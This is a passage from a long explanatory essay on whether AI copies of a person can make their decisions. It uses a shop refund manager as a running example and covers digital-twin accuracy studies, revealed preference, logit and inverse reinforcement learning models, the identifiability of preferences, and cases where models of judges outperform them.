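Park and colleagues' simulations, which used two-hour interviews, look more successful. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports their normalized accuracy on the General Social Survey as 0.83. Adding survey answers raised it to 0.86. Demographics alone gave 0.74, so the interviews and survey answers improved accuracy, but most of the score was available without them. On economic games, where participants made choices instead of reporting opinions, normalized accuracy was 0.66.

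Park and colleagues also report a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues do, but they calculated it across many questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across many people for each question. A model can do well on the first measure just by predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone. Similarly, if a system granted refunds for unopened goods and refused them for goods used for a year, its rulings would correlate with almost any manager's.

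Kinzinger and Hartmann's own twins did well even on the harder measure. The researchers built them from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 500 people, using 183 questions withheld from the twins. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. The withheld questions came from the same survey as the questions in the prompts, which probably explains much of the gap. Someone's answers about work and family help predict their other answers on those topics more than they help predict whether that person would trust a hiring algorithm.

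More data about each person improved the German twins, with diminishing returns. Most of the benefit came from the most informative three-quarters of the questions. All three models tested did better with the person's raw answers than with a written summary of them. Asking the models to reason before answering improved how well they ranked people but not their accuracy.

The type of data may also explain why personal records helped so much more in the permission and trading studies, where they added about 20 percentage points. Those records contained the same kind of decision that the model had to predict. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins had to use personality tests and old survey answers to predict responses on new topics. A refund log used to predict more refund rulings resembles the permission and trading records. Some of the gain from those records, however, may come from learning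 how often a person says yes, which a simple count would also show.

### Predicting who will differ from the average

A twin can be accurate just by giving the answer most people give to each question. To remove this advantage, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) subtracts each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, then checks whether the remainders match. Across 133 questions from Peng and colleagues' studies, the predictions closely tracked the averages, with a correlation of 0.774, but did not reliably track how individuals differed from them.

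Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in September 2026 using 12 classic experiments on judgment. Each experiment showed people one of two versions of a problem and measured how much the version changed their answers. In the framing experiment, where the two versions word the same choice differently, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The twins roughly reproduced the average effect of the wording but didn't predict whose answers would be unusually high or low.

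Across the experiments, the median of these within-version correlations was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. Twins may still contain some personal information, because noise in people's own answers makes high correlations difficult to reach. Even so, the results show that reproducing a group's behavior is poor evidence that a system can decide for one member of the group.

Personal writing hasn't been a reliable substitute for a record of decisions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. Including the posts did not consistently improve predictions, and neither did using longer selections of them. Models did best for people near the middle of the personality scales, where a guess close to the average is already fairly accurate.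 These results are a reason for caution about modeling an executive from essays and messages, though the study predicted personality scores rather than business decisions.

### Have researchers tested newer models?

Many of these results come from old models. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, the original Twin-2K-500 twins used GPT-4.1-mini, and Park and colleagues' question-by-question results are for GPT-4o. Di Cursi and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Better models might score higher, particularly on tasks that require a long history or careful reasoning.

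The available comparisons show uneven gains. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data, and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 still gave the best overall results, with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Its accuracy was 0.752 and its correlation 0.232, only slightly better than in the main test.

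Wang and colleagues compared how well older and newer models predict what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. They chose this subject partly because a person's party is relevant to the answers, which should make individuals easier to predict. With group averages removed, the correlation between predictions and people's answers rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, and from 0.017 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.111 with Llama 4 Scout. It fell from 0.195 with Qwen3.5 to 0.187 with Qwen3.8. All three newer models came closer to the average human results, so models that predicted groups better did not always predict individuals better.

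Model choice mattered more in BehaviorBench, but only for some predictions. Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 71.2% on final positions, two points below GPT-5.4. On trade direction, its best result was 64.6%, almost 11 points behind. The newest Claude model in that comparison was Opus 4.

None of these individual-level studies includes the flagship models of late 2026. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, but on differences between groups. Opus 5 got the direction of those differences right 82.9% of the time and Opus 5.5 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used only demographics.

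## Can a person's preferences be worked out from their choices?

Suppose the kitchen shop starts offering repairs. The manager's log contains no repairs, so a copy trained on it has no examples of when she would choose one. Neither a repair nor a replacement pays out cash, but a repair costs the shop less and gives the customer a mended grinder instead of a new one. Someone who knew how much she cares about each of these differences could estimate whether she would rather repair or replace the grinder in entry 412.

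Economists also infer preferences so they can predict choices under conditions they have little data on. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much, so there is little record of what Danes would do under a lower one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and others estimated car buyers' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then used the estimates to predict what would happen if Denmark cut that tax and raised the one on fuel.

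Roboticists represent what someone wants as a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. Fu and others trained programs to walk using demonstrations from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of the robot's legs. A program that had only learned to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but another that practiced using a reward function learned from them developed a new crawling gait.

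Both examples are encouraging, but the Danish result is a forecast, and the robot only has to move forward, which is a much simpler aim than a manager's.

### Choices that no stable preference fits

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that choices reveal preferences. If someone buys one thing when they could have afforded another, they must like the first at least as much as the second. The idea can be tested, because some sets of choices contradict each other.

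Say the manager has €90 a month for gifts to unhappy customers, and sends them coffee or tea.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys | What she could have bought for the same €90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | €20 | €10 | 4 coffees, 1 tea | 2 coffees, 5 teas |
| February | €10 | €20 | 1 coffee, 4 teas | 5 coffees, 2 teas |

In January she passed up 2 coffees and 5 teas, which is more of both than she bought in February. In February she passed up 5 coffees and 2 teas, which is more of both than she bought in January. If she prefers more gifts to fewer, she must prefer her January purchase to her February one and also the reverse, so no stable preference fits her choices.

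Without the assumption that more is better, or one like it, every set of purchases is consistent with maximizing a preference, because the buyer could be indifferent between everything (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

Contradictions can also form a cycle through a longer chain of purchases. Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases contains no such cycles, some continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of each good explains all of them. A utility function gives each bundle a number, higher for bundles the person likes better. A computer can quickly check for cycles and, if there are none, construct a utility function that fits.

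But the theorem shows only that a suitable function exists. Many others may fit the same purchases but rank bundles differently when the person has never chosen between them. The test is also strict, since a single careless purchase can create a cycle. A manager who sometimes rules differently on identical requests would fail this kind of test even if she knew exactly what she wanted.

The refund log has the opposite problem too. Hardly any two requests are alike, so if she refunds a kettle after 41 days and refuses a grinder after 34, we can always say she cares about some difference between them.

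### Allowing for mistakes

To learn from inconsistent choices, we need a choice model that says how likely each mistake is. The most common is the *logit* model. It gives each decision d in situation x a value v(d, x), and sets

π(d | x) = exp(v(d, x)/σ) / Σ exp(v(d′, x)/σ)

where the sum covers all the available decisions d′. The number σ measures how erratic the person is. When σ is close to zero, they almost always choose the most valuable option, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. Mistakes that cost little are more likely than mistakes that cost a lot. The formula follows from assuming that a random amount, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, adds to the value of each option, and that the person picks the highest total.

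In the refund log, for example, the manager approves 88% of €50 requests and 50% of €150 requests that are otherwise alike. Her odds of approving are about 7.3 to 1 at €50 and 1 to 1 at €150. The natural logarithms of these odds, or *log-odds*, are about 2 and 0, so the log-odds fall by about 0.02 per euro.

With two options, the log-odds equal the difference in value divided by σ. If each extra euro lowers the value of approving by k, we can learn from the log of her decisions that k/σ = 0.02, but not k or σ separately. She might care a little about money and choose fairly consistently (k = 0.02 and σ = 1), or care ten times as much and choose ten times as erratically (k = 0.2 and σ = 10). Both predict that she approves 73% of €100 requests, and their predictions match at every other amount. The data determine only the product of how much the amount matters to her (k) and how consistently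 she chooses (1/σ).

We can still compare one consideration with another, because σ cancels. If each day past the limit lowers her log-odds by 0.04, a day matters as much to her as €2, however erratic she is. We can also tell from the log that she is indifferent at €150. A system can use these trade-offs to make most of the decisions she would want.

Approval rates are harder to interpret when σ can change. Suppose that on Friday afternoons she approves 73% of €50 requests and still approves 50% of €150 ones. Her log-odds of approval then fall by only 0.01 per euro. Either she cares half as much about money on Friday afternoons or she chooses twice as erratically, and the approval rates can't show which. For the same reason, if one manager's log-odds fall more steeply than another's, that doesn't show that she cares more about money.

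There are also two ways to interpret the random amounts. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually take them to be things the person knows and the observer doesn't. Ramachandran and Amir, who brought this formula to robotics in 2007, treated the variation as error. The difference matters to the shop if the manager approves some €200 requests and a system would refuse them all. The system ignores good reasons if she approves them because she remembers a customer's phone call, but it improves on her decisions if she approves them by mistake.

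The logit model also makes the strong assumption that adding or removing an option leaves the others in the same proportions. For requests like entry 412, the manager refuses 70% of the time, replaces 15%, gives store credit 10% and refunds in full 5%. If the shop abolished store credit, the model would predict that refusals rise to about 78% and replacements to about 17%. Nearly eight in ten customers who would have received credit would be refused. That seems unlikely if she gives credit as a milder form of replacement, and nobody could tell from the log before the change whether she does.

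### Decisions with later consequences

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from decisions that can have later effects. A refund today, for example, can bring back a loyal customer or encourage another doubtful claim. In this method, the value of a decision is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, usually discounted by a factor β between 0 and 1. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward, and a system learns by trial and error to earn as much of it as possible.

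Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the person's behavior beat every alternative by the widest margin. Ziebart and others objected that real behavior is noisy and sometimes poor, and that the recorded features always leave out something the person cared about. Their method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, expects people to make mistakes. Applied to the refund desk, it would start with guesses about how much the manager cares about certain features, such as money paid out and customers kept. It would then

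1. calculate how a person with those weights would decide, using a version of the logit formula that looks ahead;
2. add up how much money those decisions would pay out and how many customers they would keep;
3. compare these totals with the totals in her log, and raise the weight on any feature that the log has more of.

The method repeats these steps until the totals match. Rawat and Rust show that it is almost the same as a model that economists had developed separately. In data held back for testing, the method predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took. A much larger system, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Both results measure routes, though, and a reward function can predict routes well without describing what drivers want.

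A person's choices are also ambiguous because she may make them for their later effects. Suppose the manager often gives store credit. She may like giving it for its own sake, perhaps because it seems fair, or she may care only about the later orders it usually brings. As long as credit brings in orders at the usual rate, both explanations can predict the same decisions. But if the shop makes credit expire after a week and most customers stop using it, a manager who likes giving credit will continue, while one who wants only the orders will stop.

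More generally, let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Adding β times the expected h of the next situation to the reward, and subtracting h of the current one, doesn't change the best decisions, because whatever is added at one step is subtracted at the next. The original and changed rewards lead to different predictions only when the consequences of decisions change, which is exactly when the shop would want to use preferences instead of copying past decisions.

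A good fit can mean little. In an extreme case, we could define the reward of each decision as the logarithm of how often the manager makes it. The model would then fit her behavior perfectly, but it would contain no more information than a copy of her behavior, and we would learn nothing about repairs from it.

Researchers usually get around the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one option in advance. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, Lee and others assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. That seems reasonable for fiction. It is riskier to assume that a refusal is worth zero to the manager, because she may hate refusing honest customers. If the assumption were wrong, the model would still fit the log, but its predictions about new situations could be wrong.

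Observing the same person under different conditions helps more. Cao and others proved in 2021 that observing choices in two environments, where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, can determine the reward function up to a constant. If the shop had already changed how long credit lasts, the rulings from before and after the change would be especially useful. However, the proof assumes that the choice model is right and that what the manager wants stayed the same.

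### Costly mistakes or distrust?

The logit example left out beliefs, such as how likely the manager thinks it is that a claim is genuine.

Say she approves a claim when it is at least 80% likely to be genuine. At exactly 80%, approving carries a 20% chance of paying a false claim, and refusing carries an 80% chance of turning down an honest customer. She is indifferent at this point, so 0.2 × (badness of a wrong approval) must equal 0.8 × (badness of a wrong refusal). She therefore considers a wrong approval four times as bad as a wrong refusal.

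But this assumes she judges the probability correctly. A manager who thinks both mistakes are equally bad, but distrusts customers so much that she estimates 50% when the true probability is 80%, would make the same rulings. A combination of distrust and weighing the mistakes unequally could also explain them.

| Cost of a wrong approval, compared with a wrong refusal | How she reads a true 80% | When a system with accurate probabilities should approve for her |
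|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | 80% | From 80% |
| Twice as high | 67% | From 67% |
| The same | 50% | From 50% |

She approves the same claims in all three rows, so no number of further rulings of this kind could show which row describes her. But a system that adopts her aims and judges probabilities accurately should refuse a claim that is 65% likely to be genuine if she strongly wants to avoid wrong approvals, and approve it if she is merely suspicious.

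*Inverse decision theory* studies what we can learn about the costs if we make assumptions about beliefs. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) starts with a person who judges probabilities correctly and always makes the best decision given the costs. It finds that difficult cases are the informative ones. Everyone would approve a claim that is certainly genuine and refuse one that is certainly false, so a log with only such claims would fit any cost ratio.

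Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are enough. To be 95% sure of finding the threshold to within five percentage points, we need 74 decisions if the claims' chances of being genuine are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If only one claim in 200 falls within five points above the threshold, and one in 200 within five points below it, we need about 740. The manager has made 1,000 rulings, but most requests are easy, so her log might be barely long enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could do much better in general.

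The method also works for some people who decide badly. For example, if the manager ignores photos, we can use everything except the photo to calculate how likely each claim is to be genuine, then look for the threshold in those probabilities. Even if we don't know which information she ignores, we can recover the cost ratio, but this requires many more decisions and a further technical condition.

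These results apply to people who use too little of the evidence, or weigh it oddly, but then set the best possible threshold on what they use. The suspicious manager in the table doesn't set the best threshold, so applying the method to her rulings would give the result that wrong approvals are four times as bad for her as wrong refusals. The method also requires the true probability that each claim is genuine, which a refund log doesn't contain.

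### Mistakes that no preference explains

Although we can't always tell what someone wants, we can sometimes show that they are making mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) develops a test for such mistakes and applies it to New York judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges' task is to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, and the data record whether those who were released failed to appear.

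A judge who predicts accurately releases defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold and detains those above it. The threshold depends on how bad the judge thinks it is to release someone who fails to appear, compared with detaining someone who would have appeared. The judge may also know things that aren't in the data. Even so, no group of released defendants should fail to appear more often than a group of detained defendants would have. If one does, the judge has ranked the two groups' risk wrongly, and no view about how bad each mistake is can justify the decisions.

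Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, but other judges' decisions can narrow the range. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 6 of them fail to appear. A lenient judge releases 90 of another 100, and 15 fail to appear. If the 10 people the lenient judge detained would all have failed to appear, the total would be 25. If the court assigns cases at random, at most about 25 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would have failed to appear had all been released. Subtracting the 6 who did fail leaves at most about 19 of the 40 detained, or 47.5%. If 55% of the people the strict judge releases from some other group fail to appear, the judge has made a systematic mistake.

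The test also needs an assumption about which characteristics may affect the judge's aims. For example, a judge might want to be more lenient with young people, so the test compares only defendants of similar ages. If every recorded characteristic could change the judge's aims, almost any pattern of decisions could be justified. Rambachan proves that without this kind of restriction, and without informative limits on the missing outcomes, mistakes cannot be detected.

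*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tested the 25 judges with the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Five to eight of them (20–32%) made systematic mistakes, depending on which characteristics the test allowed to affect a judge's aims. Where the evidence was clear, these judges underreacted to differences in risk. The largest violations all involved defendants whose predicted risk was in the lowest or highest fifth, and every judge passed when the test covered only the defendants in between.

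The choice of outcome also affected the results. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. They stress that a judge can also fail because the assumption about the judge's aims was wrong. Passing doesn't prove that a judge predicts well, either.

The same approach can partly separate a person's beliefs from how bad they consider each kind of mistake. Imagine that the refund manager approves claims from customers with clean records only when they are at least 80% likely to be genuine, but approves claims from frequent claimants at 50%. These thresholds are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. If she considers each kind of mistake as bad for one group as for the other, she must be discounting the odds for customers with clean records four times as heavily as those for frequent claimants, which means she underreacts to a customer's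 record. We still can't tell whether she is too suspicious of customers with clean records or too trusting of frequent claimants, because we don't know how bad she considers each kind of mistake, and that unknown cancels out only when we compare the two groups.

This would be hard to apply in a single shop. The shop usually learns whether a grinder was faulty only if the customer sends it back, and it has no second manager whose decisions it could compare with hers. Busy and quiet days might replace strict and lenient judges if similar requests arrive on both and the manager approves more on quiet days, but the shop would first have to work out how busy she was on each past day.

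### Any reward function fits any policy

A manager's threshold can come from her costs or her beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't identify the more natural explanation by simplicity alone.

We can describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is everything that turns wants into decisions, including beliefs, habits and biases. Together, R and p produce the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. We observe the policy and want to infer R.

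Without any restriction on the planner, every reward function fits the manager's policy, π. A planner p that ignores its input and always produces π gives p(R) = π for every reward function R. More data wouldn't change this, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Nobody would believe in such a planner, so the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then consider three absurd explanations of a policy:

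- The person wants nothing and follows π out of habit.
- The person wants only to do exactly what π does, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π does, and always makes the worst possible choice.

All three absurd explanations are at most a few lines of code longer than the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy π, sensible or not. Running that planner on that reward function produces π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three.

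The sensible explanation probably isn't that simple. It would have to specify, for example, how much more tiredness affects the manager's rulings on grinders than on kettles, and people don't agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this at length but present it as a conjecture.

Another part of their result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse everything the person wants in the true explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it receives, the two reversals cancel and the policy stays the same. For the refund manager, the reversed explanation is that she wants honest customers to lose their money but consistently acts against that goal. This explanation takes only a few more lines of code than the true one, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she likes honest customers or hates them.

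What counts as "a few" lines in the theorem depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is extremely short. More importantly, the theorem rules out inferring preferences without assumptions about how people plan, but modest assumptions might be enough. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior alone. How weak those assumptions can be and still give useful answers remains an open question.

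### Where the missing assumptions could come from

One option is to specify the biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and others, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. In the smart pantry example, a model that allows only for random mistakes would infer that the owner wants more chips. If the model allows for temptation, the old habit of buying small bags becomes evidence that the owner wants to eat fewer.

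A similar model for the refund manager might assume that a long queue affects her mistakes but not her aims. Then, if she ruled differently on similar requests on busy and quiet days, the queue would explain the difference. We would still have to assume which rulings are closer to what she wants. Most of us would choose those from quiet days, but having time to read every sad story might make her more generous than she wants to be.

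Another option is to learn the biases from examples. If we know what someone is trying to achieve in some tasks, their decisions there show how they turn aims into choices, and we can use this to interpret decisions where we don't know the aim. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes how Shah and others did this in 2019 for small artificial worlds, using known reward functions and the behavior they led to. The paper itself proposes training a model to infer reward directly from behavior, without first modeling how aims become choices.

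The shop could try a version of this by giving the manager 100 practice requests, asking her to consider only the shop's earnings, and comparing her decisions with the most profitable ones. This would help only if she makes the same mistakes in practice as at work. Practice on a quiet morning may not reveal the mistakes she makes when there is a queue on Friday.

### When the choice model is wrong

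A choice model can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The manager in the earlier example is indifferent at €150, and her log-odds of approving a request fall by 0.02 per euro. If she were so busy that she refused one request in five without reading it, she would approve about 70% of €50 requests instead of 88%, and 40% of €150 requests instead of 50%.

An ordinary logit model that doesn't allow for unread requests would fit these two numbers perfectly and put her point of indifference at about €118. A system that acted on this estimate would refuse every request between €118 and €150, though she would want to approve them if she read them.

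More data would be of limited help. At €100, the logit model predicts that she approves 56% of requests, and she actually approves 58%. Reliably distinguishing these rates would take well over 1,000 €100 requests. Even then, the shop would learn only that the model is wrong, not that unread requests are the reason.

*Supervised Reward Inference* cites results by Skalse and Abate and by Hong and others to warn that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when the choice model is wrong, including in robot control tasks, where actions vary continuously. The error in the €118 example is moderate because the model is simple and only one thing is wrong. A reward function with thousands of adjustable weights can misrepresent an unmodeled habit as a preference in many more ways.

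The usual models also treat the person's policy as fixed, even when they allow for mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies how to infer a reward function from someone who is still learning how to get what they want. The refund manager probably learned something over her two years. If she was strict at first and relaxed after seeing how many late claims were genuine, her early refusals reflect what she then believed about late claims. A model that pools all 1,000 rulings would count those refusals as evidence that she cares about deadlines.

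Despite this uncertainty, some predictions can still be made. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. The shop could look for such agreement by fitting several plausible choice models and comparing the resulting rulings. In the table of costs and beliefs, the shop would approve a claim that is 90% likely to be genuine and refuse one that is 40% likely under all three explanations. The rulings differ only between 50% and 80%. If the manager said that refusing an honest customer is just as bad as paying a false claim, and the shop had good reason to believe her, it would know to approve those claims too.

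## Which of the person's errors does a copy repeat, and which does it remove?

A copy can make better decisions than the person it learned from, even if its training never includes a correct answer. It can also turn an occasional mistake into a permanent one. The outcome depends mainly on whether the person's errors are noise or bias, and on how the system turns its learned probabilities into decisions.

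### Decisions about amounts

Suppose the manager decides how much to refund for scratched goods, and on a certain kind of request she pays €10 too much on average. Her rulings also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of €20. We can write the error in a single ruling as ε = b + u, where b is her bias and u is the noise, which averages zero. Squaring gives

ε² = b² + 2bu + u²

Over many rulings the middle term averages out to zero, because b stays the same and u is as often too high as too low. That leaves

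mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where "noise" means the standard deviation of u. The manager's error is 10² + 20² = 500. A copy that always pays her average amount has the same bias and no scatter, so its error is only 100. If we swap the two figures, so that she overpays by €20 with a scatter of €10, her own error is still 500, but the copy's is 400.

In the earlier example, where the manager ruled on five disguised versions of one case, her mean squared error is 440, of which 400 comes from bias. A copy that always granted her average of 30% would repeat the bias and remove the other 40, about a tenth of the error.

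A real copy has to estimate her average from a limited log. If it averages 25 rulings with a scatter of €20, chance adds a squared error of 400/25 = 16 to the error from the bias. With only four rulings, it adds 100.

A copy can also repeat biases that cancel out across the log. If the manager overpays by €10 on kettles and underpays by €10 on grinders, her average error is zero, but a copy that distinguishes kettles from grinders repeats both mistakes. A cruder model that used only the price would average out the mistakes, along with any differences she has good reason to make between kettles and grinders.

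### Yes-or-no decisions

When the decision is whether to approve or refuse, the errors a copy repeats depend on how it chooses, because a refusal and an approval have no average. It can sample, deciding at random with the learned probabilities, or it can always take the most likely decision. Suppose the manager wrongly refuses 20% of requests about leaking kettles and 60% of late requests about goods that arrived broken.

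| How often she makes the mistake | Copy that samples | Copy that takes the likeliest decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% |

The copy that samples is wrong as often as the manager, though not always about the same customers. The copy that takes the likeliest decision gets every request of the first kind right and every request of the second kind wrong. If the shop received only these two kinds of request, this copy would make fewer mistakes than the manager as long as fewer than a third of requests were of the second kind. With equal numbers of each, the manager would be wrong 40% of the time and this copy 50%.

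When there are more than two options, a copy that always picks the person's most common decision can repeat a mistake every time, even if the person makes it less than half the time. The mistake only has to be more common than each alternative. For requests like entry 412, the manager refuses 70% of the time and offers a replacement 15% of the time. On reflection she would offer a replacement, so she is right 15% of the time. A copy that samples from her distribution of decisions is also right 15% of the time, while one that always picks her most common decision is never right.

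Language models have a setting called *temperature* that adjusts between these two. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and as the temperature approaches zero, it almost always takes the most likely option. At 0.5, the usual formula squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The model then makes the 20% mistake 6% of the time and the 60% mistake 69% of the time.

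### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Psychologists were replacing people with models of those people's judgments decades ago, a method called *judgmental bootstrapping*. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the best-known test. It used 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had completed the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, which gave 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate how psychotic each patient seemed on an 11-step scale.

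For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. The fitting used no diagnoses, so the equation could reflect only what the psychologist tended to do. Goldberg then measured the *validity* of the psychologist's ratings and the equation's predictions, meaning their correlation with the actual diagnoses. Typical validity was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations. The difference is small, but 86% of the equations had higher validity than the psychologist they were fitted to.

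The *lens model equation*, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd developed and Tucker reformulated, shows where the gain comes from:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the psychologist's validity.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnoses from the scores.
- Rₛ is how well the psychologist's own linear equation predicts the psychologist's ratings.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations. It is 1 if the psychologist weighs the scores in the best proportions.
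- C is the correlation between what the two equations fail to predict. It is positive if the psychologist tends to depart from their own equation in the right direction.

The model always follows its own equation, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears and its validity is G·Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the model's validity is 0.31. Multiplying by the psychologist's Rₛ of 0.77 reduces this to 0.24. The psychologist's departures from the equation were slightly useful (C = 0.08) and add about 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg observed. The model therefore gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost about 0.05 because it leaves out the parts of the psychologist's judgment that a linear equation can't express.

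Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. This averaged judge had a validity of 0.35, and a model of it had 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model had less left to remove. C had also risen to 0.13, so replacing the averaged judge with a model could lose more validity.

Poor weights reduced the models' accuracy much more than inconsistency had reduced the psychologists'. Removing one person's inconsistency raised the correlation by 0.03, whereas using the best weights would have raised it by about 0.15 more. The best linear equation reached 0.46, and a simple formula using five of the scores reached 0.44. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a psychologist who called far too many patients psychotic could still score well.

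The models needed little data. When Goldberg fitted each one to about 86 patients, a tenth of the total, and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still beat their psychologist. In the setting where the psychologists were most accurate, models fitted to 33 patients beat them 62% of the time. A log of 1,000 refund rulings would be enough to fit an equation of this size, but a modern copy usually has many more weights to learn.

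### How often the model wins

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting stock returns. It counts the model as ahead of the person on 42 tasks, although on six of the 52 the listed difference rounds to zero. The average gain in validity was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices (mostly students) and 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the evidence that copying an expert this way helps is fairly weak.

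On some tasks the model did no better than the person. Roose and Doherty asked 16 managers at insurance agencies to predict which life insurance salesmen would succeed, giving them up to 64 pieces of information about each one. Models of the managers had a validity 0.08 lower than the managers' own. The linear equation may have missed useful combinations of information, or there may have been too few judgments to estimate so many weights. In Grebstein's study, clinicians and students estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests, and the models' validity was 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the judges'. Each judge had rated only 30 patients, on ten measures. On four weather-forecasting tasks the difference was zero, as we would expect if the forecasters were already consistent.

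A neural network can learn combinations of cues that a linear equation can't, so it should keep more of a person's good judgment. But it will also keep more of their systematic errors, such as a habit of distrusting late claims only when the customer mentions travelling. In Goldberg's study, some of the psychologists' peculiar habits may have disappeared just because the equation was too simple to represent them.

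*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 1,440 people recruited online. Each person estimated the average high temperature in every month of the year for three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern. Half could consult a model of an American city's temperatures. For each person and city, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the 12 estimates and replaced the estimates with the curve's values.

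The curves reduced the average error from 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit to about 15.4 for people working alone, and from 12.7 to about 12.1 for people with the model's help. Smoothing therefore removed only about 5% of the error in each case. It helped most with cities in the Southern Hemisphere and made no clear difference with American ones. Someone who doesn't know that Sydney is warm in January will put the peak in the wrong half of the year, and smoothing can't move it. Some of the gain also came from the researchers, who built into the curves their knowledge that temperatures change gradually from month to month. We have no similar rule for how a manager's rulings should vary from one request to the next.

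### A proof that a copy can beat its source

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for models that learn probabilities. They say a model achieves "transcendence" when it outperforms every expert whose decisions it learned from.

A model sampled at temperature 1 can't outperform the best expert it learned from if every expert is equally likely to have decided each case. It reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its average performance is the average of theirs. With a single expert, the copy does exactly as well as the expert.

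At a low temperature, a copy of one expert can do better than the expert. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who picks at random from all the options with probability ρ and otherwise makes the best decision. Say the manager has four possible rulings and picks at random 80% of the time. She makes the best ruling with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2, so a copy that always picks her most likely ruling is always right.

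The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that learns the probabilities perfectly. More importantly, it assumes that her mistakes are spread evenly over the options. If she wrongly refuses 60% of the time, refusal is the most likely ruling, and lowering the temperature makes the copy refuse more often. People's mistakes tend to cluster. In the chess study described earlier, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify players from their blunders alone, which would be impossible if blunders were random.

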